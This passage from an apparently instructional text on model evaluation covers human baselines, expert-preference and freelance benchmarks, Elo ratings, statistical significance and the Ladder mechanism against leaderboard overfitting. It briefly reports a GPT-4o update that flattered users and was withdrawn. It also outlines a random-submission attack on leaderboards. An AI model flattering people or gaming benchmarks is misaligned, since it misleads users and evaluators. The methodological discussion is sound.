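A very large gain is also a reason to check the baseline. McGreivy and Hakim found 14 fair comparisons, in which the largest stated speedup was four- to fivefold, and 60 with weak baselines, in which stated speedups reached a millionfold. Large gains can be real, and the Fourier neural operator kept a sevenfold advantage after the correction. But if a new network is a thousand times faster than a method that specialists have refined for decades, the first check should be whether the older method was producing a much more accurate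 answer.

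## Comparing models with people, and by people's votes

For many tasks, the obvious alternative to a network is a person. Researchers give people the same test as a model and call the people's score a human baseline. A model that matches the baseline has reached "human parity", and one that exceeds it is "superhuman". Regulators make a similar comparison when they hold self-driving cars to the standard of human drivers. People can also judge models by choosing which of two outputs they prefer.

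### The 5.1% figure

In 2015 Russakovsky and colleagues, who organised the ImageNet competition, published what became the best-known human baseline in image recognition, an error rate of 5.1%. It came from one person, who practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 test images. For each image he made five guesses from a list of all 1,000 classes, as the models did. A second annotator practised on 100 images, labelled 258 and got about 12% of them wrong.

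Within months, researchers at Microsoft reported a network with an error of 4.94% and claimed in their paper's title to have surpassed human-level performance. The network beat the better annotator by 0.16 percentage points, while the two annotators were seven points apart. The better annotator made some of his mistakes because he had not realised that the right class was on the list. Many others were between similar classes, such as breeds of dog, and a dog breeder would have made different mistakes. The Microsoft researchers cautioned that the result did not mean machines were better than people at recognising objects in general.

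### What a human score depends on

In *Position*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind systems such as chatbots. They concluded that the methods were neither rigorous nor well documented enough to measure differences between people and models reliably, even though claims of superhuman performance are common.

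Whether a model counts as better than people can depend on which people it is compared with. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 difficult science questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* page, experts with PhDs answer 65% of them correctly, while skilled people from outside the field answer 34% correctly, even with web access. A model that scored 50% would do much better than the non-experts but well below the experts. Current models score above 90% and beat both groups, but most benchmarks report results for only one group of people.

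A human baseline also depends on how participants are paid and how hard they try. Suppose the questions have four options, and four fifths of the participants try hard and each get 95% right. The rest earn the same whatever they answer, so they click at random and get about 25%. The average is 81%. A model that scores 85% beats this baseline, although it does worse than every participant who tried.

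The comparison also depends on how researchers combine people's answers. If three people are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right 97.2% of the time. A model that is right 95% of the time is more accurate than each person but less accurate than the majority vote. A hospital that already asks three radiologists to vote should therefore compare the model with their vote.

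The comparison also depends on the test conditions. A model may have seen thousands of similar questions in training, while a participant sees the format for the first time. Participants may have ten seconds or an hour, with or without a calculator, and readers often can't find out which conditions applied. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited the reports behind 101 benchmarks for models that interpret images. Only 49 had a human baseline. Of those, only one stated a time limit and only one gave the screen resolution, which affects whether a person can read small print in a picture.

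*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological capabilities, lists what a report should state about a human baseline:

- how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how the researchers recruited them;
- the conditions of the test, including what resources participants could use;
- how the people performed, and any differences between their test and the model's;
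- the reason for the choice of summary, if it is neither the mean nor the measure used for the model.

A report without a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible. Judging by the examples above, readers would also want to know how much people were paid, how much time they were allowed and how much practice they had.

Even a well-documented claim of parity covers only what the test measured. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation describes it as "effectively reaching human parity" on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. He bases this on the model needing fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. This is strong evidence that the model works out new puzzles efficiently, but it doesn't show whether the model could do an accountant's work.

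### Work that experts prefer

Some researchers therefore compare finished pieces of work. For *GDPval*, a benchmark built at OpenAI, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. The professionals, from 44 occupations, wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs and supplied a finished piece of work for each. One task is to prepare a price quote for medical equipment, and another is to write a report on an insurance claim.

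For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the professional's work with a model's. The experts saw the two versions unlabeled and chose the better one or declared a tie. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. In 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5.

Such figures depend on how ties are counted. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, report that GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of comparisons and tied 14%, while GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting won 50% and tied 21%. Pro leads by ten percentage points if only wins are counted, and by three if ties are included.

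Work that loses a comparison can still be acceptable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked more experts to review comparisons that GPT-5 had lost. Their most common verdict was that the model's work was acceptable but weaker than the professional's. About 29% of the ratings were bad or catastrophic. About 3% were catastrophic, a category that included insulting a customer or giving a wrong diagnosis. In about another 23%, the new expert thought the model's work was better. Preferences between two reports are partly a matter of taste, and two experts agreed on only 71% of comparisons.

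Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time a model would save. Suppose a professional asks the model for a draft, checks it, and does the whole task alone if the draft isn't good enough. The expected time is

$$T = M + R + (1-w)H,$$

where $M$ is the model's working time, $R$ the time needed to check the draft, $w$ the model's win rate and $H$ the time the professional needs alone. For GPT-5, $M$ was about 4.5 minutes, $R$ was 109, $H$ was 404 and $w$ was 39%, so $T$ is about 360 minutes. The model produced drafts 90 times faster than a person, but the professional finished only 1.12 times faster. With the older GPT-4o, whose win rate was 12.5%, the professional would have finished sooner by ignoring the model.

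### Work that a client would accept

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) started from jobs that freelancers had already done for clients. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the 240 projects took the freelancers 29 hours and cost the clients $633 on average. One client wanted a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations showing their features.

Three trained evaluators compare the AI system's files with the freelancer's. They judge whether the AI's work satisfies the brief at least as well, "such that it would be accepted by a reasonable client", and the majority decides. The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but almost every project fails, so agreement would be high even by chance. Two people who each passed a random 3% of projects would agree on about 94% of them.

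When the index was released in October 2025, the best system succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By mid-2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. GPT-5.5 therefore matches or beats professionals in most GDPval comparisons, yet fails about fifteen in sixteen freelance projects:

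| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Professionals wrote them, based on their jobs | Freelancers' past paid projects |
| Typical output | Text, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, designs |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| What counts as success | An expert prefers the model's work or declares a tie | The work is at least as good as the freelancer's and a client would accept it |
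| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |

The wording of the two tests probably explains little of this gap, because both compare the model with a professional and count equal quality as success. Taken literally, the Remote Labor Index fails a model's work when the freelancer's was better, even if a client would accept the model's work.

Brand and Burnham attribute the low scores on the Remote Labor Index to longer projects and to models' weakness with images, sound and video. The Center for AI Safety's results support the second explanation more than the first, because models were no less successful on the projects in the index that had taken people longer. Models couldn't transcribe music, which is quick for a skilled musician, but they finished some coding and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. A model that writes good reports but can't work competently in 3D software will do well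 on GDPval and badly on the Remote Labor Index. For a bathroom redesign project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and untextured.

The tools and time available to a model also affect its score. The first evaluations allowed one hour per project, according to Brand and Burnham. The 2026 runs allowed up to 24 hours and added a second AI agent to criticise the work before submission. The spending limit was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. Some of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% may therefore come from more time and better tools rather than better models.

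Neither benchmark includes the conversation in which a client or manager explains what they want. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their length on average, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. Brand and Burnham conclude that even very high scores would show that people can delegate separate tasks, not whole jobs.

### Code that a maintainer would merge

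Software allows a more direct test of acceptance, because an open-source project's maintainers decide whether to merge a proposed change into its code. Benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified instead run automated tests on the change. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed these tests. The AI agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to revise their changes after criticism.

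*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark based on whether maintainers would merge a change. Developers who maintain 36 open-source projects helped to write its 150 tasks, spending more than 40 hours on each one. For every task, they listed requirements that a change must meet before they would merge it, and lesser criteria such as readability. A change that misses any requirement scores zero, and any other change's score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

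One task was to write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for only the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines directly to the same place. The output was identical to a correct solution's, so no test of the output could detect the fault. But if someone later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line of each long warning would go there, so the maintainers would not merge the code.

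In June 2026, Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. On version 1.1, OpenAI reported 64.5% on the full set for GPT-6 Astra and 64.9% for Fable 5. It had given Astra extra instructions for the test, including "The goal is clean, mergeable code." Such a small difference is hard to interpret when one model had extra guidance. A harder version, FrontierCode 2.0, followed in October, and in November Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2.

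FrontierCode measures whether a model's code is good enough, without comparing it to a programmer's. Automated tests and a language model apply the maintainers' criteria to each new change, so a score is a prediction of what the maintainers would decide if they read the change themselves.

### From votes to ratings

When people judge models against each other, no professional's work is needed. On Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in 2023, a visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for one. The site combines the votes into a rating for each model, using a formula that chess organisations use to rate players. If models $A$ and $B$ have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, then

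$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

Suppose $A$ is 100 points ahead. The exponent is $-100/400 = -0.25$, and $10^{-0.25}$ is about 0.562, so $A$ should win $1/1.562$, or about 64%, of the votes. A 10-point lead gives 51.4%, and a 400-point lead gives 91%.

A computer calculates the ratings by finding the numbers that make the recorded votes most probable. If $A$ wins 640 votes out of 1,000 against $B$, its lead is $400\log_{10}(640/360)$, or about 100 points. The formula also predicts results between models that voters have never compared. If $A$ leads $B$ by 100 points and $B$ leads $C$ by 100, then $A$ should beat $C$ 76% of the time. This prediction can fail because a single number per model can't represent preferences that change with the type of question. For example, voters might prefer $C$ to $A$ on programming questions, and those might be the questions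 they ask.

The votes determine only the differences between ratings. Add any constant $c$ to every rating, and

$$(R_B + c) - (R_A + c) = R_B - R_A,$$

so every predicted vote stays the same. Someone has to fix the scale by choosing a number for one model. Artificial Analysis, for example, runs its own version of GDPval, called GDPval-AA, and sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. It could have chosen 0 or a million.

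For the same reason, a rating can't show whether either answer was right. Suppose two chatbots multiply 127 by 82. One answers 10,314 with neat steps, and the other answers 9,000 with none. Both are wrong, but 64% of voters prefer the first. Two chatbots that always multiply correctly could split the votes the same way because one explains itself better. In both cases, the chatbots' ratings would differ by 100 points.

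This matters when a rating replaces a comparison with people. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a release announcement from July, reported GDPval-AA ratings instead of wins and ties against professionals. GPT-5.6 Sol was rated 1,747.8 and GPT-5.5 was rated 1,493.7, a difference of 254 points, which implies that the newer model should win about 81% of comparisons with the older one. The ratings don't show how often its work would match a professional's. According to Brand and Burnham, GDPval-AA did not use the professionals' work, and another AI model did the judging.

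An evaluator can include a person in the ratings. The Remote Labor Index reports a success rate and also ratings that fix the human professional at 1,000, so a model rated above 1,000 should win most comparisons with the professional. This is a useful reference point, but the rating is still relative to that person's work and has the same uncertainties as any other human baseline.

### What sways a vote

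A voter can easily see that an answer is long, tidy or friendly, but checking whether it is true may take some work. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of length, using a language model as the judge. It compared GPT-4's ordinary answers with those the same model gave when told to be detailed or brief. Although the model's knowledge was the same, the detailed answers won 64.3% of comparisons and the brief ones won 22.9%.

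The usual correction estimates the advantage of length and subtracts it. The formula gets an extra term:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A - k d)/400}},$$

where $d$ measures how much longer $A$'s answer is, and $k$ is the number of rating points that a unit of extra length is worth. The computer estimates $k$ from the votes together with the ratings. Suppose $A$ wins 64% of votes, a lead of 100 points, but its answers are so much longer that length accounts for 60 of them. Its corrected lead is 40 points, so it should win only about 56% of votes when the answers are equally long.

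Dubois and colleagues applied a correction of this kind, which lowered the detailed version to 51.6% and raised the brief one to 41.9%. In 2024, Chatbot Arena introduced a similar adjustment for human votes, covering length as well as headings, bold type and lists. Length had by far the largest effect. Some small models with long, heavily formatted answers fell in the rankings, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

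The correction can go too far, because an answer may be longer for good reasons. If a model wins votes by covering an exception that its rival left out, the adjustment wrongly attributes part of that win to length. Appearance raises the same difficulty. In the original GDPval study, Claude Opus 4.1 did best overall and was particularly strong on layout, while GPT-5 was particularly strong on accuracy. A general instruction to check content and layout and avoid wordiness raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points. Good layout is part of the job when preparing slides for a client, but it is no reason to trust the numbers on them.

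Flattery is harder to correct for, because a computer can't count it as easily as words or headings. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with their mistaken belief to one that corrected it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively agreeable. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and small-scale trials had suggested that users liked the new version. The company then said it would test models directly for flattery before releasing them, rather than rely on users' approval.

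Hiding the models' names reduces another source of bias but doesn't eliminate it. Patwardhan and colleagues warn that their experts may have recognised some models by their style. OpenAI's models often used long dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. Companies can also influence a voting leaderboard by choosing which versions of a model to enter.

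Replacing human judges with an AI model saves money but introduces new errors. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it passed about as many projects by older models as people had. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, whereas people passed 6.25% and 8.33%. It still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did. In one project, GPT-5.5's picture of a bathroom did not match its 3D model. A judge has to open and inspect the 3D file to notice this, and the automated judge could not use the software reliably.

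## Testing whether the difference is real

On FrontierCode's 150 tasks, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5 finished 0.4 points apart. A different set of 150 similar tasks could easily have reversed their order, so an evaluator who measures a lead has to work out how large a lead could arise by chance alone.

Suppose a company tests two models on the same 1,000 items. The old model gets 900 right and the new one 915, a lead of 1.5 percentage points.

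### Separate samples

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as a random draw from a much larger supply of possible questions. A different draw would give a somewhat different score, and the standard error measures the typical size of that variation. For a model that gets a share $p$ of $n$ items right, it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

This is 0.95 points for the old model and 0.88 for the new one. If each model had answered its own separate set of 1,000 items, the standard error of the lead would be

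$$SE_{\text{lead}} = \sqrt{0.95^2 + 0.88^2} \approx 1.3 \text{ points}.$$

Dividing the lead by its standard error gives $z \approx 1.2$. If the two models were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about one time in four. By convention, researchers call a difference significant if $z$ is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which happens by chance one time in 20. The 95% interval is the lead plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or −1.0 to 4.0 points, so the new model could plausibly be anywhere from one point worse than the old one to four points better.

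### The same items

In fact both models answered the same 1,000 items. The items that both got right, or both got wrong, contribute nothing to the lead. It comes entirely from the $b$ items that the new model fixed and the $c$ items that it broke (its negative flips). The paired standard error uses only these:

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

The same two scores can hide very different numbers of changed items:

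| Fixed | Broken | Standard error (points) | z | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 20 | 0.74 | 2.0 | 0.05 to 2.95 |
| 75 | 60 | 1.16 | 1.3 | −0.8 to 3.8 |
| 92 | 77 | 1.30 | 1.2 | −1.0 to 4.0 |

Pairing helps when the models tend to fail on the same items. If the sample happens to include many of those items, both scores fall and the lead barely changes. In the last row, the models' mistakes are unrelated, so the new model misses about 8.5% of items whether or not the old one got them right. Pairing then gives the same standard error as separate samples. If the models tended to fail on different items, the paired standard error would be larger than the one from separate samples, but the evaluator should still use it.

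The first row is only just significant, but an exact version of the test gives a p-value of about 6%, which is how often 55 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 35 to 20. It would be unwise to base a decision on which side of 5% the result falls.

Readers who have only the two totals can't count the changed items, but they can estimate the paired standard error. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of language models. When each model gave one answer per question, the paired standard error was usually close to the standard error of a single model's score. In the example, that is 0.95 points, which gives a $z$ of about 1.6.

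### Seeds and tuning

These calculations cover only the choice of items. Training is random too, because a network starts from random weights and usually sees its training examples in random order. Both depend on a number called the seed, so repeating the training with another seed gives a different network.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) at first compared training recipes as if repeating a recipe would reproduce its score. When one recipe was repeated with only the seed changed, the variation between runs was roughly twice the error bar that people usually quote. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) measured standard deviations of 0.62 to 0.97 points across seeds on a score for overlap with a reference text, and concluded that a difference of about one point between single runs can't be interpreted. Paired tests on the items had found several differences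 between models on this score, but none remained clear once the variation between seeds was included.

Suppose that retraining moves each model's accuracy, measured over an unlimited supply of items, with a standard deviation of one point. Even in the favourable case of 35 fixed and 20 broken, the standard error of the lead rises to

$$\sqrt{0.74^2 + 1^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.6 \text{ points},$$

and $z$ falls to 0.9. Training each model five times and comparing the averages would bring the standard error down to about 1.0. Whether an evaluator needs to do this depends on the claim. A company choosing between two finished networks can ignore the seeds, because it will use those exact networks. A researcher who claims that a new training method is better can't.

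Running more seeds doesn't correct for unequal tuning, because a badly tuned baseline does worse on every run. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) examined this problem in optimizers, the procedures that adjust a network's weights during training. Many papers had claimed that a new optimizer was much faster than AdamW, the usual choice. After careful tuning of 11 optimizers, most of the claimed advantage disappeared. For models with 1.2 billion weights, the largest tested, the best alternatives were only about 1.1 times as fast as AdamW. The optimizers' ranking also often changed during training, so stopping a comparison early could lead to the wrong choice.

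Giving two optimizers the same settings does not tune them equally. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) lists nine groups of settings that a strong AdamW baseline should tune, and warns that using AdamW's settings for a new optimizer can put the new one at a disadvantage. The amount of tuning can also matter. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) found that tuning separately for each task helped the Muon optimizer much more than it helped NAdamW. A generous tuning budget therefore favours Muon, so readers need to know whether the budget was similar to their own.

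### Prompt wording

Language models are also sensitive to how a question is worded. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions of eight benchmarks without changing the right answers, for example by adding typos, extra spaces or quotation marks, or by having another model reword the question. In more than 1,800 runs, a single type of alteration changed the ranking of six openly available models in 63% of cases.

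That figure counts any change in the order, including a swap between two nearly equal models, so it doesn't mean that rankings usually change drastically. The size of the effect also varied greatly. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, the most harmful changes to individual words lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points, while rewording whole questions lowered it by less than half a point. Romanou and colleagues ran each test once, so some of the variation may come from randomness in the models' answers.

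Pairing two models on the same prompt cancels any effect that is the same for both, but not the advantage one model gets from a prompt that happens to suit it. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested six embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a computer can compare them, on 11 tasks with about 40 prompts for each. An evaluator could put a model first by choosing the prompt, even if that model came last with the default one. Averaging over several prompts makes this much harder.

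When another AI model grades the answers, its prompt can also affect the results. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested six models on 400 types of harmful request, varying only the grader's prompt. The share of answers graded as harmful changed by up to 24.2 percentage points, and several models in the middle of the ranking swapped places.

Adding more test items doesn't solve this problem. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) uses data from Chatbot Arena to show that when 95% intervals ignore the choice of grader and prompt, they contain the right value less often as the number of items grows. The extra items narrow the interval but leave it centred on a value that the particular grader and prompt have shifted.

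### Clustered questions

The standard error formulas assume that the test items are independent. Many reading tests include several questions about the same passage, and one error in interpreting the passage may lead a model to get all of them wrong. Ten questions about one passage therefore provide less information than ten unrelated questions.

Miller measured the effect on three benchmarks, using models from Anthropic, where he works. DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error of the score was 0.44 points when he treated every question as independent, and 1.34 when he accounted for questions sharing a passage. MGSM has 250 maths problems, each in several languages, and its standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62. On RACE-H, another reading test, the standard error rose by only about a tenth.

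If every cluster has $m$ items, and the differences between the two models have correlation $\rho$ within a cluster, the standard error grows by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

Suppose the company's 1,000 items are ten questions about each of 100 documents, and $\rho$ is 0.1. The factor is then about 1.38, so the standard error rises from 0.74 to 1.02 and $z$ falls from 2.0 to 1.5.

### Sampled answers

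A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on mathematics benchmarks. Scores varied by 5 to 15 percentage points between runs on the two smallest benchmarks, AIME 2024 with 30 problems and AMC 2023 with 40. One more correct answer on AIME raises the score by 3.3 points. One model's AIME score also differed by up to 8 points depending on which computing cluster ran it.

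They then retested published training methods, with ten runs per model on the small benchmarks. OpenRS's developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points over their starting model. In the retest, the starting model averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024 and the three OpenRS versions averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%. None of these improvements was significant. Another method, DeepScaleR, reached 37.0% and also improved significantly on other benchmarks.

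Asking each question several times reduces this noise. If a model answers each question $K$ times, the variance of its average score over $n$ questions is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{questions}} + \frac{V_{\text{answers}}}{K}\right),$$

where $V_{\text{questions}}$ reflects how much the questions differ in difficulty for the model and $V_{\text{answers}}$ reflects the randomness of its answers. Miller works through a case in which the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1. A second answer to each question cuts the variance by a third, and four answers cut it by half. No number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

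*Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) used 32 answers per problem, and the standard deviation between its repeated AIME evaluations was only 0.7 to 1.2 points. But the test had only 30 problems. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026) points out that repeated runs on fixed questions can't establish whether two models differ, because they leave out the variation from choosing the questions. That variation is usually the larger source of uncertainty in a single model's score, but much of it cancels in paired comparisons, where Wang found that randomness in the answers was typically the larger source.

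Miller advises against removing the randomness in a model's answers by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls it, to zero. In his example with true-or-false questions, a 60% chance of a right answer becomes certain success and a 40% chance becomes certain failure. The variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. This equals the total variance with a single random answer per question before the change, but extra answers can no longer reduce it.

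### How small a lead a test can detect

The power of a test is the probability that a real lead of a given size will be statistically significant. Researchers often aim for 80%. The smallest lead a test can detect with this power is about 2.8 times the lead's standard error (1.96 for significance plus 0.84 for power).

With 35 items fixed and 20 broken, the company's test can reliably detect a lead of about 2.1 points or more. If the true lead is 1.5 points, a test of this size will give a significant result only about half the time. The company would need about 1,900 items to detect that lead with 80% power, or about 4,700 if the models disagreed as often as they did with 75 items fixed and 60 broken.

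Wang's rule of thumb gives rough figures for other test sizes, with one answer per question:

| Test | Items | Detectable lead at 50% accuracy | Detectable lead at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 26 points | none (over 10 points needed) |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 10 points | 6 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 6 points | 4 points |
| The company's test | 1,000 | 4 points | 2.7 points |
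| A very large test | 10,000 | 1.4 points | 0.8 points |

Averaging over several answers per question can considerably reduce the difference needed for significance. For HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, Wang calculated that the measured difference between two models with about 50% accuracy must be 11 points if the evaluator treats their scores as separate samples. Pairing the scores by question lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers lowers it to between 2 and 4 points for typical pairs of models.

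Low power also makes published leads too large. If the true lead is 1.5 points and the standard error is 0.74, only measured leads above about 1.45 are significant. If researchers publish only those, the average published lead will be about 2.1 points. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing language models, cites a 2020 finding by Dallas Card and colleagues that standard language test sets are too small to detect many of the differences that papers report as significant.

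### Many attempts on one test set

Suppose the company had tried 20 new versions, all exactly as good as the old model, and reported only the best. If the 20 tests were independent, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one version appeared significantly better. The tests share the same items and the same old model, so they are not quite independent, but reporting only the best version still makes a false positive more likely.

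The *evalci* library offers a correction called Holm's procedure, which sorts the comparisons by $p$-value. A $p$-value is the probability that two equally good models would show a gap at least as large as the observed one by chance. With 20 comparisons, the smallest $p$-value must be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19 and so on, until one fails. The company's best case has a $p$-value of about 0.04, so it would fail even if the company had tried just two versions. The evaluator has to count every comparison, including unreported ones.

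Holm's procedure assumes that the developer chose the versions without using the test results. In a competition, people see each score and use it to decide what to submit next. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how far someone can climb a leaderboard this way without learning anything about the task. Suppose the answers are all yes or no, and the leaderboard reports the error on $n$ hidden labels:

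1. Submit $k$ lists of random answers.
2. Keep the lists with an error of at most 50%.
3. For each item, take the majority vote of the lists that remain.

Each list kept in step 2 agrees with slightly more than half of the hidden labels by luck. The vote adds up these small advantages, much as boosting combines weak rules. With 4,000 hidden labels and 400 random lists, the final list should match about 57% of the labels used for the leaderboard. On any other labels, it is still right half the time. Kaggle, which hosts many such competitions, rounded its scores to five decimal places. Blum and Hardt note that this rounding is far too fine to stop the attack, which works with scores accurate only to about $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.016 here.

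### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to publish a new score only when it is clearly better than the previous best. The organiser chooses a step size $\eta$ and then, for each submission:

1. computes its error on the hidden test set;
2. checks whether this is lower than the published best error by more than $\eta$;
3. if so, publishes the new error, rounded to the nearest multiple of $\eta$, as the new best;
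4. if not, publishes the old best again.

Suppose the old model's published error is 10% and $\eta$ is 0.5 points. The new model's error of 8.5% becomes the new best. A later version with an error of 8.2% gets the reply "8.5%", so its developer can't tell whether it was slightly better or much worse. With $\eta$ at 2 points, even the new model would get the reply "10%".

The guarantee concerns the leaderboard error, the largest gap at any time between the published best score and the true expected error of the best submission so far. With a suitable $\eta$, after $k$ submissions and with high probability,

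$$\text{leaderboard error} \le O\!\left(\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}\right).$$

The $O$ means the bound leaves out a constant factor. If the organiser publishes every score, the random-submission attack can force an error of at least order $\sqrt{k/n}$. With 4,000 labels, going from 100 to 1,000 submissions makes $\sqrt{k/n}$ 3.2 times as large, but raises the Ladder's bound by only about 6%.

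The proof limits what a participant can learn. The published error starts no higher than 1 and falls by steps of about $\eta$, so it can improve only about $1/\eta$ times. The participant's history of replies depends only on when those improvements came and what the rounded scores were. This allows at most about $2^B$ different submissions, where $B$ is roughly $\frac{1}{\eta}\log\frac{k}{\eta}$. The list of possible submissions doesn't depend on which test examples the organiser drew, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to all of them at once, as it did to the finite class of rules in agnostic learning. It gives a sampling error $\varepsilon$ of about $\sqrt{B/n}$. *The Ladder Mechanism for ML Competitions*, an online explanation of the proof, sets $\varepsilon$ equal to $\eta$, which makes both about $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$.

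Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error below the order of $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$, which leaves a gap between the Ladder's error and this bound. In *Climbing a shaky ladder*, Hardt (2017) narrowed this gap with a randomised version whose error shrinks as $1/n^{0.4}$ instead of $1/n^{1/3}$. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes another approach, in which analysts query the test set only through a differentially private algorithm, whose answers barely depend on any single example.

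To avoid choosing $\eta$ in advance, Blum and Hardt made a version that uses one paired standard error as the step. It would publish the company's new model whether the model had fixed 35 items and broken 20 or fixed 75 and broken 60, since $z$ is above 1 in both cases. They call this use of a significance test mainly heuristic because it ignores the number of attempts, but it withstood the random-submission attack in their experiment. They also reran 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition, and the rankings hardly changed.

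That competition had shown little overfitting to begin with, and this may be typical. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) compared public rankings with final rankings on fresh data in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Blum and Hardt's explanation is that a developer who uses the test set only to check whether a new model clearly beats the last one is already following the Ladder. Small test sets may be easier to overfit. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that several methods with significant gains on AIME 2024 showed no significant gains on AIME 2025, which they attribute to overfitting.

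### What to report

An evaluator should report the difference and its confidence interval, since neither the two scores nor the word "significant" shows how large or small the lead could be. Miller also recommends reporting the number of questions and clusters, and the correlation between the two models' scores. If questions are independent and marked right or wrong, a reader can recompute the paired standard error from the total number of questions and the number that each model got right and the other got wrong.

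The report should also state how many versions, prompts and settings the developers tried, and which data they used to choose among them. If they chose on the test set, the ordinary confidence interval no longer applies, and the simplest remedy is to test the chosen model once on new items. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also checks the procedure by comparing two samples from the same model. A procedure that regularly finds a difference between those samples will also find false differences between models.

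Finally, the evaluator should decide before the test on the smallest difference that would matter. Suppose switching models is worthwhile only for a gain of at least one point. With 35 items fixed and 20 broken, the interval runs from 0.05 to 2.95 points, so the new model is probably better, but the gain may be less than one point. With 75 fixed and 60 broken, the interval runs from −0.8 to 3.8, and the company needs more items before it can decide. On 100,000 independent items, if the same share changed as in the first case, a lead of only 0.2 points would be statistically significant, with an interval from about 0.05 to 0.35. The company could then conclude that the new model is better, but not by enough to justify switching.

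## Looking for what an average improvement hides

Even if the company's new model is better by enough to justify switching, its lead is a net figure in which the 35 items it fixed offset the 20 it broke. A customer whose invoices the old model always read correctly and the new one misreads does not benefit from those 35 fixes.

### Cases that an update breaks

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, use the term negative flip for a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of all $N$ test cases that flip this way:

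$$\text{NFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\text{old model right and new model wrong on case } i].$$

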